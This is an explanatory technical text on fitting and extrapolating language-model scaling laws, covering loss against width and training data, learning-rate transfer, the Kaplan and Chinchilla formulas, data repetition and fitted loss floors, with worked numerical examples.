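Even a long and tidy trend can fail because of a setting that nobody thought to change. Luke Metz, in *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, gives an example from his time at Google. He trained simple networks with three hidden layers to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.0003, the value that worked best at widths of 64, 128 and 256. He then trained eight networks of different widths at this rate, and their losses lay close to a straight line:

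loss = 7.0 − 0.275 × log(width)

The line fit the data over more than a hundredfold range of hidden-layer sizes. Metz extended it by a little over a factor of ten and trained a network of that size. The network's perplexity was far worse than the line predicted, and worse than that of considerably smaller networks.

To find out why, he trained networks of 12 widths at 12 learning rates, three times each, for a total of 432 runs. The best learning rate fell steadily as width increased. At a rate of 0.0003, the widest network's updates were much too large, and with a smaller rate its perplexity came close to the original line.

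A unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, the training method Metz used, moves each weight by roughly the same amount however many weights the unit has. If those movements mostly push the sum in the same direction, one step changes the sum 32 times as much in a unit with 8,192 inputs as in a unit with 256. At some width, the steps become too large for training to work well.

Jozefowicz and colleagues ran almost all of their experiments at a learning rate of 0.2 and lowered it tenfold in a few cases that they don't identify. They used a different training method, AdaGrad, so Metz's result does not apply directly. But some of the gap between 35.2 and 37.9 could come from a learning rate that suited 2,048 units better than 8,192, and readers can't check this from the published table.

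Metz suggests treating the fitted line as the best achievable performance and any shortfall from it as a sign that something needs tuning. This is sensible engineering advice, and it was right in his example, but it is risky for forecasters because anyone who attributes every shortfall to tuning will never notice that a trend has ended. Metz points out that after the learning rate is corrected, the next factor of ten might expose a problem with the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights or the numerical precision.

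### Width-aware parametrization

One way around the problem is to build the correction for width into the network. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, do this with a set of rules called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. The aim is for one training step to change every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. When training with Adam, the main rules are:

- For weights between hidden layers, divide the learning rate by the width.
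- For the output table, divide the learning rate by the width and start with smaller weights, of a size proportional to 1/width instead of 1/√width.
- For the input table of word vectors, leave the learning rate unchanged.
- In a transformer's attention step, divide the scores by the length of the vectors being compared, not by its square root.

Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not be enough, because the word vectors change by the same amount per step at any width. A rate low enough to keep the output stable in a very wide network would leave the word vectors almost untrained. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a standard transformer with a width of 8,192 did worse than its μP counterpart even at its own best learning rate.

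Their experiments also show how much the apparent effect of width depends on these settings. With standard rules and a small learning rate, wider transformers did better until the pattern failed at a width of 2,048. With a large learning rate, wider ones could do strictly worse. Under μP, a four-layer transformer improved or held level as they widened it from 256 to 32,768, except for a brief stretch early in training. They ran each width only once because of the cost.

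In practice, developers can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, then used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with a width of 4,096 and 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run. The large model's validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and its perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark was 20.5, against 21.7. They used their own tokenization, so these perplexities should not be plotted with those of the LSTMs. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and also ran at lower numerical precision, so some of the 0.05-nat difference in loss may not come from tuning.

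The dropout setting does not carry over, because the right amount of regularization depends on the size of both the corpus and the model. If μP had existed in 2016, it could have removed the doubt about the learning rate at 8,192 units, but not the gap between perplexities of 37.9 and 32.2.

Variants of μP are now common in language models whose developers publish their recipes, but its theory has held up less well. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) took measurements inside transformers of different widths during training. They found that a wider layer responds more strongly to the same relative change in its weights, as μP assumes, only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, kept training similar across widths, provided that μP's lower learning rate did not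 also weaken the decay. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning of training gave most of the benefit of μP. Good settings can still carry over from narrow to wide models, but these results make it harder to predict from theory how far.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that μP transferred the best learning rate across widths, but that longer runs still needed a lower one. Developers tend to train wider models on more text, so a learning rate that is too high for the longer runs can distort a curve of perplexity against width, even when the team has adjusted the rate correctly for width.

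### Why loss might fall with width

The fits so far are purely empirical. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) offer an explanation for why width should lower the loss at a particular rate. A model has to represent many features, meaning words or properties of text, as vectors with as many dimensions as the model's width. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 vectors at right angles to each other, while vocabularies often have more than 50,000 tokens. If the model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, their vectors must overlap, and each feature interferes a little with others.

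A toy model compresses a list of up to 10,240 features, some common and others rare, into far fewer numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Adjusting the weight decay controls how many features the model stores.

With weak superposition, the model stores the most frequent features without interference and ignores the rest, and its loss is proportional to how often the ignored features occur. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as the width to the power −(α − 1). For α = 1.2, the exponent is −0.2, so the loss falls slowly. If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss may not follow a power law.

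With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between the feature vectors. For random unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. In the toy model, this held for several quite different distributions of feature frequency, but the loss fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest (α above about 1.5).

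Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of published transformers, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the tables that score the vocabulary, the average squared overlap between token vectors was roughly proportional to 1/width. They also fitted the models' losses on several datasets with

loss = C / width^α + constant

where the constant could differ for each family and dataset. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained in 2022, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published relation between loss and parameter count.

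An exponent of 0.9 doesn't contradict the 0.15 implied by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, because their formula has no constant. If the loss fell from 3.0 to 2.5 as the width doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, a fit with a constant of 2 would give an exponent of 1, since the loss above the constant halves. A fit with no constant would give 0.26.

The account fits the 2016 LSTMs badly. If loss fell as 1/width toward a constant, the second doubling of width should have reduced it by half as much as the first, but the reductions were 0.115 and 0.098 nats. A match was not to be expected anyway, because the vectors multiplied by the vocabulary table in these LSTMs are the projections, which have 512 numbers in all three. The extra hidden units can't have reduced the overlap between those vectors, and presumably helped the network remember more of the sentence. In the 8,192-unit network, the projection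 has 2,048 numbers, which should reduce the average squared overlap to a quarter of its value in the other three. That is another reason not to place this network on a curve fitted to the narrower ones.

The evidence for transformers is suggestive. The toy model has no attention or feed-forward layers and minimizes squared error instead of predicting words, and Liu and colleagues did not solve it mathematically. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), accepts that the measurements support Liu and colleagues' interpretation of the vocabulary table but objects that the measurements do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The evidence would be more convincing if measured interference predicted how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies.

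Depth also complicates the fit, because wider models in the four families tend to have more layers. A follow-up paper, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 data points reconstructed from the Chinchilla study. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3. Liu and colleagues think depth helps mainly because many layers do similar work and their errors partly average out. The formula was off by only 0.4% on average, but it has seven adjustable parameters, and the effect of depth is much less certain than that of width.

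If width and depth each contribute a term of this kind, widening a model without deepening it can lower the loss only to a level set by the number of layers and the data. According to Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper, models grew largely in width up to about 70 billion parameters, but between 70 and 700 billion they seem to have grown mainly in depth. A forecaster who plotted the loss of the largest of these models against width alone would see it keep falling while the width hardly changed.

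## Fitting perplexity against training data, and against both together

The width curves for the 2016 LSTMs are for a fixed training set of about 800 million words. Forecasting the effect of a larger corpus requires a second curve, of loss against the amount of text, and a formula that combines the two.

### How to measure a data curve

Researchers shuffle one large corpus so that every part contains the same mixture of text. They then take subsets of increasing size, usually doubling each time, train models on each subset, and test all the models on the same held-out text.

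Researchers fitting perplexity against training data also have to choose a model size for each subset, because a single network's curve reflects that network's limits as well as the benefit of more text. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained two LSTMs to translate German into English, one with 208 hidden units per layer and one with 512, and trained each on every subset. Each network's error rate followed a power law plus a constant, falling quickly at first and then leveling off as the network ran out of capacity. When they picked the best network for each subset, the error kept falling over a longer range, roughly as the corpus size to the power −0.128.

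Finding the best network takes a lot of training. Hestness and colleagues first found the best sizes for the smallest and largest subsets. For each subset in between, they guessed a size from the previous one and trained a range of networks around that size, often with several learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text per training step). The whole study, which also covered images and speech, used about 50 years of processor time.

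### The data curve for word prediction

For word prediction, Hestness and colleagues used between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark. Their LSTMs resembled those of 2016, but without dropout and with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. They also tested recurrent highway networks, which do several layers of computation between one word and the next. Both designs gave nearly the same curve:

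loss ∝ (words of training text)^(−0.0656)

A summary table in the same paper gives −0.070 for the highway networks. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate as the corpus grew.

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 30, so its loss is 3.401 nats. Doubling the training text multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0656), or 0.956, which gives 3.250 nats and a perplexity of 25.8. A second doubling lowers the perplexity to 22.3. Lowering it from 30 to 20 takes about 7 times as much text, and halving the loss would take nearly 39,000 times as much. The exponent comes from networks with a small vocabulary, so these figures are only a rough guide to the full benchmark.

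The network has to grow along with the text. The best two-layer LSTM's parameter count grew in proportion to the corpus size to the power 0.69, so twice the text calls for 1.6 times the parameters. The 7 times as much text needed for a perplexity of 20 would call for 3.8 times as many parameters. If recurrent weights dominate the LSTM, the hidden layer grows more slowly than the parameter count, because those weights increase with the square of the width. Doubling the text would then call for a layer 27% wider, compared with 61% wider if the word tables dominate.

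The curve is straight partly because of tuning. When the training subsets reached about 10% of the benchmark, the losses began to drift above the line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor settings and tuned the batch size and learning rate further, after which the losses fell on the line or just above it. They were probably right about the cause, but the extra tuning makes the largest subsets a weaker test of the power law than if all subsets had been tuned equally.

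### Models and corpora that are too small

Extrapolating the data curve and the width curve separately fails because each extrapolation holds only while the other quantity isn't limiting the model. In speech recognition, Hestness and colleagues found that a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. Kaplan and colleagues found that with a fixed amount of text, making transformers larger eventually stopped helping and led to overfitting.

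They combined both effects in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

- L is the loss on test text, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, without the word tables.
- D is the number of tokens in the training corpus.
- α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103 set how quickly the loss falls with parameters and with text.
- N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³ set the overall level, and depend on the vocabulary.

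The second term disappears with unlimited text, leaving a power law in parameters, and the first disappears with an unlimited model, leaving a power law in text. The table gives the formula's losses for nine combinations of parameters and text.

| Parameters | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.96 | 2.79 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.79 | 2.42 | 2.33 |
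| 10 billion | 2.75 | 2.23 | 2.00 |

For the model with 100 million parameters, going from 1 to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.17 nats, but going from 10 to 100 billion lowers it by only 0.02 because the model is too small for the larger corpora. With 1 billion tokens, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by just 0.04 nats because the corpus is too small. Increasing both tenfold from the smallest combination lowers the loss by 0.54 nats, far more than the sum of the reductions from increasing each separately.

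The losses for 10 billion parameters or 100 billion tokens are extrapolations, because the experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens. The formula fit well except on the smallest subsets (about 20 million tokens), where models overfit very early in training.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the text a model needs to avoid noticeable overfitting grows as its parameter count N to the power 0.74, so a model with eight times the parameters needs roughly five times the text. The LSTM results imply about 20 times the text for the same increase in parameters, if the best model size grows as the corpus size to the power 0.69. Regularization probably accounts for some of this difference. Hestness and colleagues deliberately removed it, so their larger networks would have overfit sooner, while Kaplan and colleagues trained their transformers with 10% dropout and stopped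 once the test loss no longer fell.

### A formula with a loss floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a simpler formula to more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- E = 1.69 is the loss floor, which they interpret as the entropy of the text, meaning the loss of a perfect predictor.
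- A / N^α, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the extra loss from having only N parameters.
- B / D^β, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

Here N includes the embedding parameters. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, which was less than one pass through the corpus. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that these constants fit the underlying data poorly, but they are good enough to show how the formula works.

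A transformer with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 has approximately 12 × layers × width², or 1.21 billion, parameters, excluding the embedding tables. Doubling the width quadruples the count to 4.83 billion.

| | Width | Tokens (billions) | A / N^α | B / D^β | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,048 | 24 | 0.332 | 0.509 | 2.531 | 12.6 |
| Width doubled | 4,096 | 24 | 0.207 | 0.509 | 2.407 | 11.1 |
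| Text quadrupled | 2,048 | 96 | 0.332 | 0.346 | 2.367 | 10.7 |
| Both | 4,096 | 96 | 0.207 | 0.346 | 2.243 | 9.4 |

In this formula, the reductions in loss add up, so 0.125 nats from the width and 0.164 from the text make 0.289 from both. They don't add up in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, where a larger corpus increases the benefit of a larger model. Even with separate terms, increasing only the width or only the text can lower the loss only so far. With 24 billion tokens, widening the model can't bring the loss below 1.69 + 0.509 = 2.20 nats, a perplexity of 9.0. A power law fitted to width alone would predict losses below that limit at large enough widths.

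### How to divide the computation

Training a transformer takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. In the example above, either doubling the width or quadrupling the text therefore takes four times the original computation, but quadrupling the text gives the lower loss. Developers with a fixed amount of computation have to decide how to divide it between parameters and tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. They found that the best number of parameters grew as computation to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as computation to the power 0.27. With ten times the computation, the model would be about 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as many tokens. For the same increase, Hoffmann and colleagues advised multiplying parameters and tokens each by about 3.2.

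"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated the best balance of parameters and training tokens for a given compute budget in three ways. The first method trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and found which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the lowest loss. The third calculated the best balance from a formula fitted to the losses. In these three estimates, the optimal number of parameters grows as compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. The small difference matters when extrapolating. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the formula gives 4.1 trillion training tokens, while the other methods give 1.5 to 1.7 trillion.

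To test the advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 80 |
| Width | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Parameters (billions) | 280 | 70 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 300 | 1,400 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 7.75 | 7.16 |

Chinchilla is half as wide as Gopher but predicts text better, including on every part of the Pile. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla trained on four times as much text, so it is more likely to have seen some of the test material. Plotting these two models against width alone would suggest that widening a transformer raises perplexity. In their formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 nats to its loss and its limited training text adds 0.25, so its corpus was much too small for a model of its size.

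### Why the advice differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blame Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice partly on the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the final loss is lowest when the rate finishes falling as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Partway through that schedule, a model's learning rate is still high, and its loss is higher than it would have been on a shorter schedule. Treating these partial results as finished runs makes training on less text look less effective than it is. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the schedule hardly mattered for fully trained models, but the best way to divide computation between model size and training data depends on runs that stop well before a model is fully trained.

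Model size also seems to have mattered. Many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the later ones had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the plot of lowest achievable loss against computation, even on logarithmic axes, so extrapolating from small models gives a different forecast than extrapolating from large ones. They also compared the two recommendations at 10²¹ operations. The earlier one called for about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs for about 2.9 billion, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

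Later work points to the same causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, says the earlier advice was biased toward large models and short runs because it was extrapolated from the early part of training. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), citing a 2024 study by Pearce and Song, says fitted coefficients can depend on the range of model sizes.

The way the two teams counted parameters could produce such a dependence. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a transformer with 6 layers and a width of 256 has 4.7 million parameters without its word table and 17.6 million with it. A transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 85 million without the table and 124 million with it. The larger model is therefore 18 times the size of the smaller one by Kaplan and colleagues' count, which leaves out the table, but only 7 times the size when the table is included. As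 a result, an exponent fitted to small models will be higher if the parameter count leaves out the word tables, though the tables hardly matter for large models.

### The ratio of tokens to parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues' advice is often summarized as 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives when a fixed ratio makes sense. If C is the amount of computation, then at the best balance:

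D / N ∝ C^((α − β) / (α + β))

When α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the best ratio stays constant. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the exponent is 0.097, so the best ratio rises by 25% for every tenfold increase in computation and triples over five such increases.

The ratio also depends on the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. The best model size and amount of text again grew at equal rates, but for the same computation these models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla recommended.

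Developers often depart from the ratio on purpose. GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter. More recent developers have gone far above 20 because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If a plot of loss against width combines models from before and after this change, the apparent effect of width will include the effect of differences in training text. A forecaster can avoid this by fitting both terms, or by using only models with a similar ratio.

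### Running out of text

Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Developers who run out of new text can train on the same text several times, but the formula's data term assumes that every token is new.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much repetition is worth. They trained more than 400 transformers with up to 8.7 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes through the text. They then replaced D in the formula with an effective number of tokens:

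D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. While R is small, repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As R grows, the effective number of tokens, D′, approaches a limit of about 16 × U.

The table applies this to the 2,048-wide transformer and 24 billion different tokens, using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. The losses are only illustrative, because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted constants to their own data.

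| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Effective tokens (billions) | Loss | Loss if all tokens were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2.531 | 2.531 |
| 4 | 96 | 89 | 2.375 | 2.367 |
| 16 | 384 | 252 | 2.286 | 2.256 |
| 40 | 960 | 357 | 2.261 | 2.203 |

Four passes over the same text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text. This agrees with experiments in which a model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass on 178 billion tokens. Going from 16 to 40 passes takes 2.5 times as much compute and lowers the loss by 0.025 nats.

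The 2016 LSTM with 2,048 units showed a similar pattern, improving more between its fifth and tenth passes through the benchmark than over the next forty.

On a plot of loss against tokens processed, repeating training data bends the curve upward, and a forecaster could easily mistake this for the loss floor. New text would still lower the loss, which it could not do at a true floor.

Muennighoff and colleagues use a similar formula for models that are large relative to the available text. Extra parameters lost value faster than extra passes over the data, so they recommend spending additional computation on both, but slightly more on passes. With only 100 million different tokens, they got the lowest loss from models with 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters, trained for roughly 20 to 60 passes. This more than halved the loss but took about 7,000 times the computation. The formula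 cannot describe runs in which the model gets worse partway through training. This happened to some models trained for 44 passes, and their final loss was much higher than predicted.

Other kinds of text can also help. Adding computer code helped as much as having up to twice as many tokens, even when the models were tested only on ordinary language. Ensembles can also get more out of a limited corpus.

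More recently, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tuned training for repeated text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They tried between 8 and 64 passes and searched for the best learning rate and weight decay for each corpus size, partly following a 2025 procedure by Kim and colleagues. Their curve describes the loss when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. A formula fitted to models with standard settings may therefore underestimate how much careful training can gain from repeated text.

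### Deriving the data exponent from the text

Hestness's team measured an exponent of −0.066 and Kaplan's team measured −0.103, but neither could calculate its exponent beforehand. Cagnetta and colleagues propose calculating the exponent in advance from two statistics of the training text.

Their starting point is that earlier words make the next one easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. Let H_n be the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. They assume that it approaches its final value as a power law:

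H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other statistic is how strongly tokens n places apart are related. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the pair occurs at that distance with how often it would occur by chance. They summarize the table of differences by its largest singular value, which measures its strongest pattern. This strength falls roughly as n^(−β). (This β has nothing to do with the one in the loss formula.)

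A model has to detect such a pattern in a limited sample. With P training tokens, random variation in the counts is proportional to 1/√P, so a pattern at distance n stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than some multiple of 1/√P. The longest usable distance, n*, therefore grows with the corpus:

n* ∝ P^(1 / (2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss is close to H at n*. Substituting n* into the power law for H_n gives

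loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ / (2β))

In this account, more text helps mainly by letting the model use words from further back.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of children's-style stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
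|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ / (2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, smallest five corpora | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all corpora in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predicted exponent agrees well with the measured one, even though the team did not adjust γ or β to match the loss curves. For TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts downward as the fit includes larger corpora. The team expects the prediction to fail once n* approaches the longest context a model can use. As a more demanding test than matching one slope, they also plotted the loss at each context length separately and rescaled the curves by the same two exponents. The rescaled curves nearly coincided.

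The prediction relies on trained models as well as the text. Counting cannot measure H_n for long contexts, because almost every long sequence occurs only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models and checked that other architectures gave similar values. For WikiText, only the first three context lengths had settled enough to use. They also fitted straight lines to the losses without subtracting H_∞, although the derivation concerns the loss above that floor. The match supports the formula over the range they measured but gives little evidence of where the curve ends.

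That range is small by current standards. The longest usable distance was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether their account holds at that scale. The account also covers only the case where the amount of training text limits performance, so it gives no exponent for hidden-layer width.

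If the exponent depends mainly on the text, different architectures should share it, and the LSTMs and highway networks of 2017 nearly did. The exponent also depends on the unit of prediction. On the same benchmark, Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of about −0.094 for networks that predicted characters instead of words. The theory would be awkward to apply to the One Billion Word Benchmark, however, because its sentences are shuffled. Once a model can use the whole sentence, it can no longer improve by using longer context, and the data curve should begin to flatten.

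## Choosing the curve and testing how far it extends

A power law is only one of many curves that fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Several of them can fit the results from the same small models about equally well but predict very different results for large ones. The three smallest LSTMs that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained show how much the choice of curve matters. They had 512, 1,024 and 2,048 hidden units and reached perplexities of 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7, respectively.

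### Four curves through three points

A forecaster could fit a power law to the perplexity of these LSTMs, or to their loss, as Kaplan and colleagues did for transformers. The forecaster could also add a loss floor, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, or instead fit a straight line to perplexity against the logarithm of width.

As in the earlier fit, each least-squares line at 1,024 units equals the average of the three values, and its slope per doubling is half the difference between the outer two. A network with 8,192 units is three doublings beyond 1,024.

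- **Power law in perplexity.** This is the line from the earlier fit, which gives 35.2 at 8,192 units. On it, the logarithm of perplexity is 3.881 at 1,024 units and falls by 0.1067 per doubling.
- **Power law in loss.** The logarithm of the loss averages 1.3559 and falls by 0.0275 per doubling. At 8,192 units it is 1.2734, so the loss is 3.573 nats and the perplexity is 35.6.
- **Straight line in log width.** Perplexity averages 48.67 and falls by 5.2 points per doubling, which gives 48.67 − 15.6 = 33.1.
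- **Power law in width with a loss floor.** This curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all three points. Doubling the width from 512 lowered the loss by 0.1155 nats, and doubling it again lowered the loss by 0.0980, or 0.849 times as much. If the gains keep shrinking by that factor, the next two are 0.0832 and 0.0706 nats. The loss at 8,192 units is then 3.624 nats, a perplexity of 37.5.

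With the floor, all the gains beyond 2,048 units add up to only 0.550 nats, however wide the network gets. The loss can never fall below 3.227 nats, which is a perplexity of 25.2:

loss = 3.227 + 3.34 × width^(−0.237)

The table also gives the width at which each curve reaches a perplexity of 12, a rough estimate of how well people predict such text.

| Curve | At 1,024 units (measured: 48.2) | At 8,192 units | Width for a perplexity of 12 |
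|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in perplexity | 48.5 | 35.2 | 8.9 million |
| Power law in loss | 48.4 | 35.6 | 78 million |
| Straight line in log width | 48.7 | 33.1 | 136,000 |
| Power law with a loss floor | 48.2 | 37.5 | never |

The widths are calculated from the same slopes. Under the power law in perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity has to fall from 3.881 to 2.485, which takes 13.1 doublings from 1,024 units. With the straight line, perplexity has to fall by 36.67 points, which takes 7.05 doublings.

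Three points are too few to choose among these curves. The curves with two adjustable numbers all come within 0.5 of every measured perplexity, and the exact fit of the curve with the floor is not evidence for that curve. The two wide LSTMs don't settle the choice either. The one without dropout scored 37.9, close to the prediction of the curve with the floor, while the one with dropout scored 32.2, closest to that of the straight line. Both also had larger projections than the narrow networks.

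The straight line must fail eventually, because it falls below a perplexity of 1 at about 590,000 units. Perplexity can't go below 1, which means predicting every word with certainty. The line could still be the best of the four curves at 8,192 units.

The fitted floor is especially sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the middle LSTM had scored 48.4 instead of 48.2, the floor would be at a perplexity of 14; at 48.0, it would be 31. Each of these 0.2-point changes is only 0.004 nats of loss. According to *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), the random starting weights alone can change a model's loss by up to 4%, which would be about 0.15 nats for this LSTM. Even if the LSTMs varied far less than that, a second training run could have moved the floor substantially.

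### What a fitted floor measures

Better models soon went below 25.2. Jozefowicz and colleagues reached 23.7 in the same paper by averaging several models' predictions, and by 2019 a transformer had lowered the benchmark record to 21.8. That is a loss of 3.08 nats, about 0.15 below the fitted floor.

A model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, which is zero for a perfect predictor and positive for any other. Apart from chance variation in the test text, every measured loss is therefore an upper limit on the entropy. Based on the transformer's score, the entropy of this benchmark's text is at most about 3.08 nats per word, even if a curve fitted to the LSTMs implies a higher floor.

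A floor fitted to width estimates the entropy plus all the losses that extra width cannot remove. The three LSTMs trained on the same 800 million words, had the same 512-number projection, and learned from connections between words only within 20-word stretches. More text or a different design could lower the loss further, which would move the floor. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, for example, a floor fitted to width would include the data term.

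The recurrent networks that Williams and colleagues trained on the same benchmark give still other floors, even though the entropy of the text was the same in every case. Fitting the same kind of curve to their networks with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units puts the floor at a perplexity of 15, while fitting it to those with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units puts it at 32. Among their narrowest networks, the loss fell more with each successive doubling of units, so no floor fits.

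### A language with a known floor

Fitted floors are hard to check for English because nobody knows the true floor. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, avoided this problem by training models on an artificial language with known probabilities. They derived its grammar from 500,000 parsed sentences from books. The grammar has about 2.5 million rules, each with a probability. One rule might turn a sentence into a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and another might turn a noun into "dog". Jumelet and Zuidema applied the rules at random to generate 7.5 million training sentences, or 97 million tokens.

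The grammar also determines how likely each next word is. An algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the ways the grammar could produce a sentence with a given beginning. Dividing the total for the first ten words by the total for the first nine gives the probability of the tenth word. The average loss calculated from these probabilities is the true floor.

| Predictor | Next-word perplexity |
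|---|---|
| The grammar itself | 183.1 |
| Transformer of the GPT-2 type, 12.7 million parameters | 192.8 |
| Transformer of the OPT type, 15.6 million parameters | 194.2 |

The transformers' perplexities came within 5% and 6% of the floor, which is a difference in loss of 0.05 and 0.06 nats. But Jumelet and Zuidema computed the floor on a sample of only 1,100 tokens because the algorithm is slow. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, which is a guess, the average over 1,100 tokens is uncertain by about 0.08 nats, more than either gap. Much of that error would cancel if they scored the models on the same tokens. The GPT-2-type model's log-probabilities also tracked the grammar's very closely, which suggests that the gap is small.

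A second experiment shows that someone who sees only the data curve could easily mistake a plateau for the language's entropy. Jumelet and Zuidema also trained masked models, which guess a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. As the training text grew, these models seemed to level off at about 500,000 sentences, while the next-word models kept improving. But the best masked model in the main comparison had a perplexity of 71.1, above the true floor of 63.9 for that task. Masked models with more layers did better, so the plateau was not the lowest perplexity the language allows.

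The value of 183.1 is a poor guide to perplexity on real English. The same GPT-2 design had a lower perplexity, 115.0, when Jumelet and Zuidema trained it on the original book sentences, because those sentences contain many predictive cues that the grammar had lost.

### Testing on held-out models

For real text, the practical check is to predict models that played no part in the fit:

1. Fit the curve to the smaller models and predict the largest ones.
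2. Resample the smaller models and refit the curve many times, to see how much the prediction depends on which models are in the data.
3. Repeat this with other plausible curves and fitting methods.
4. Report the range of predictions, including those from curves that fit slightly worse.

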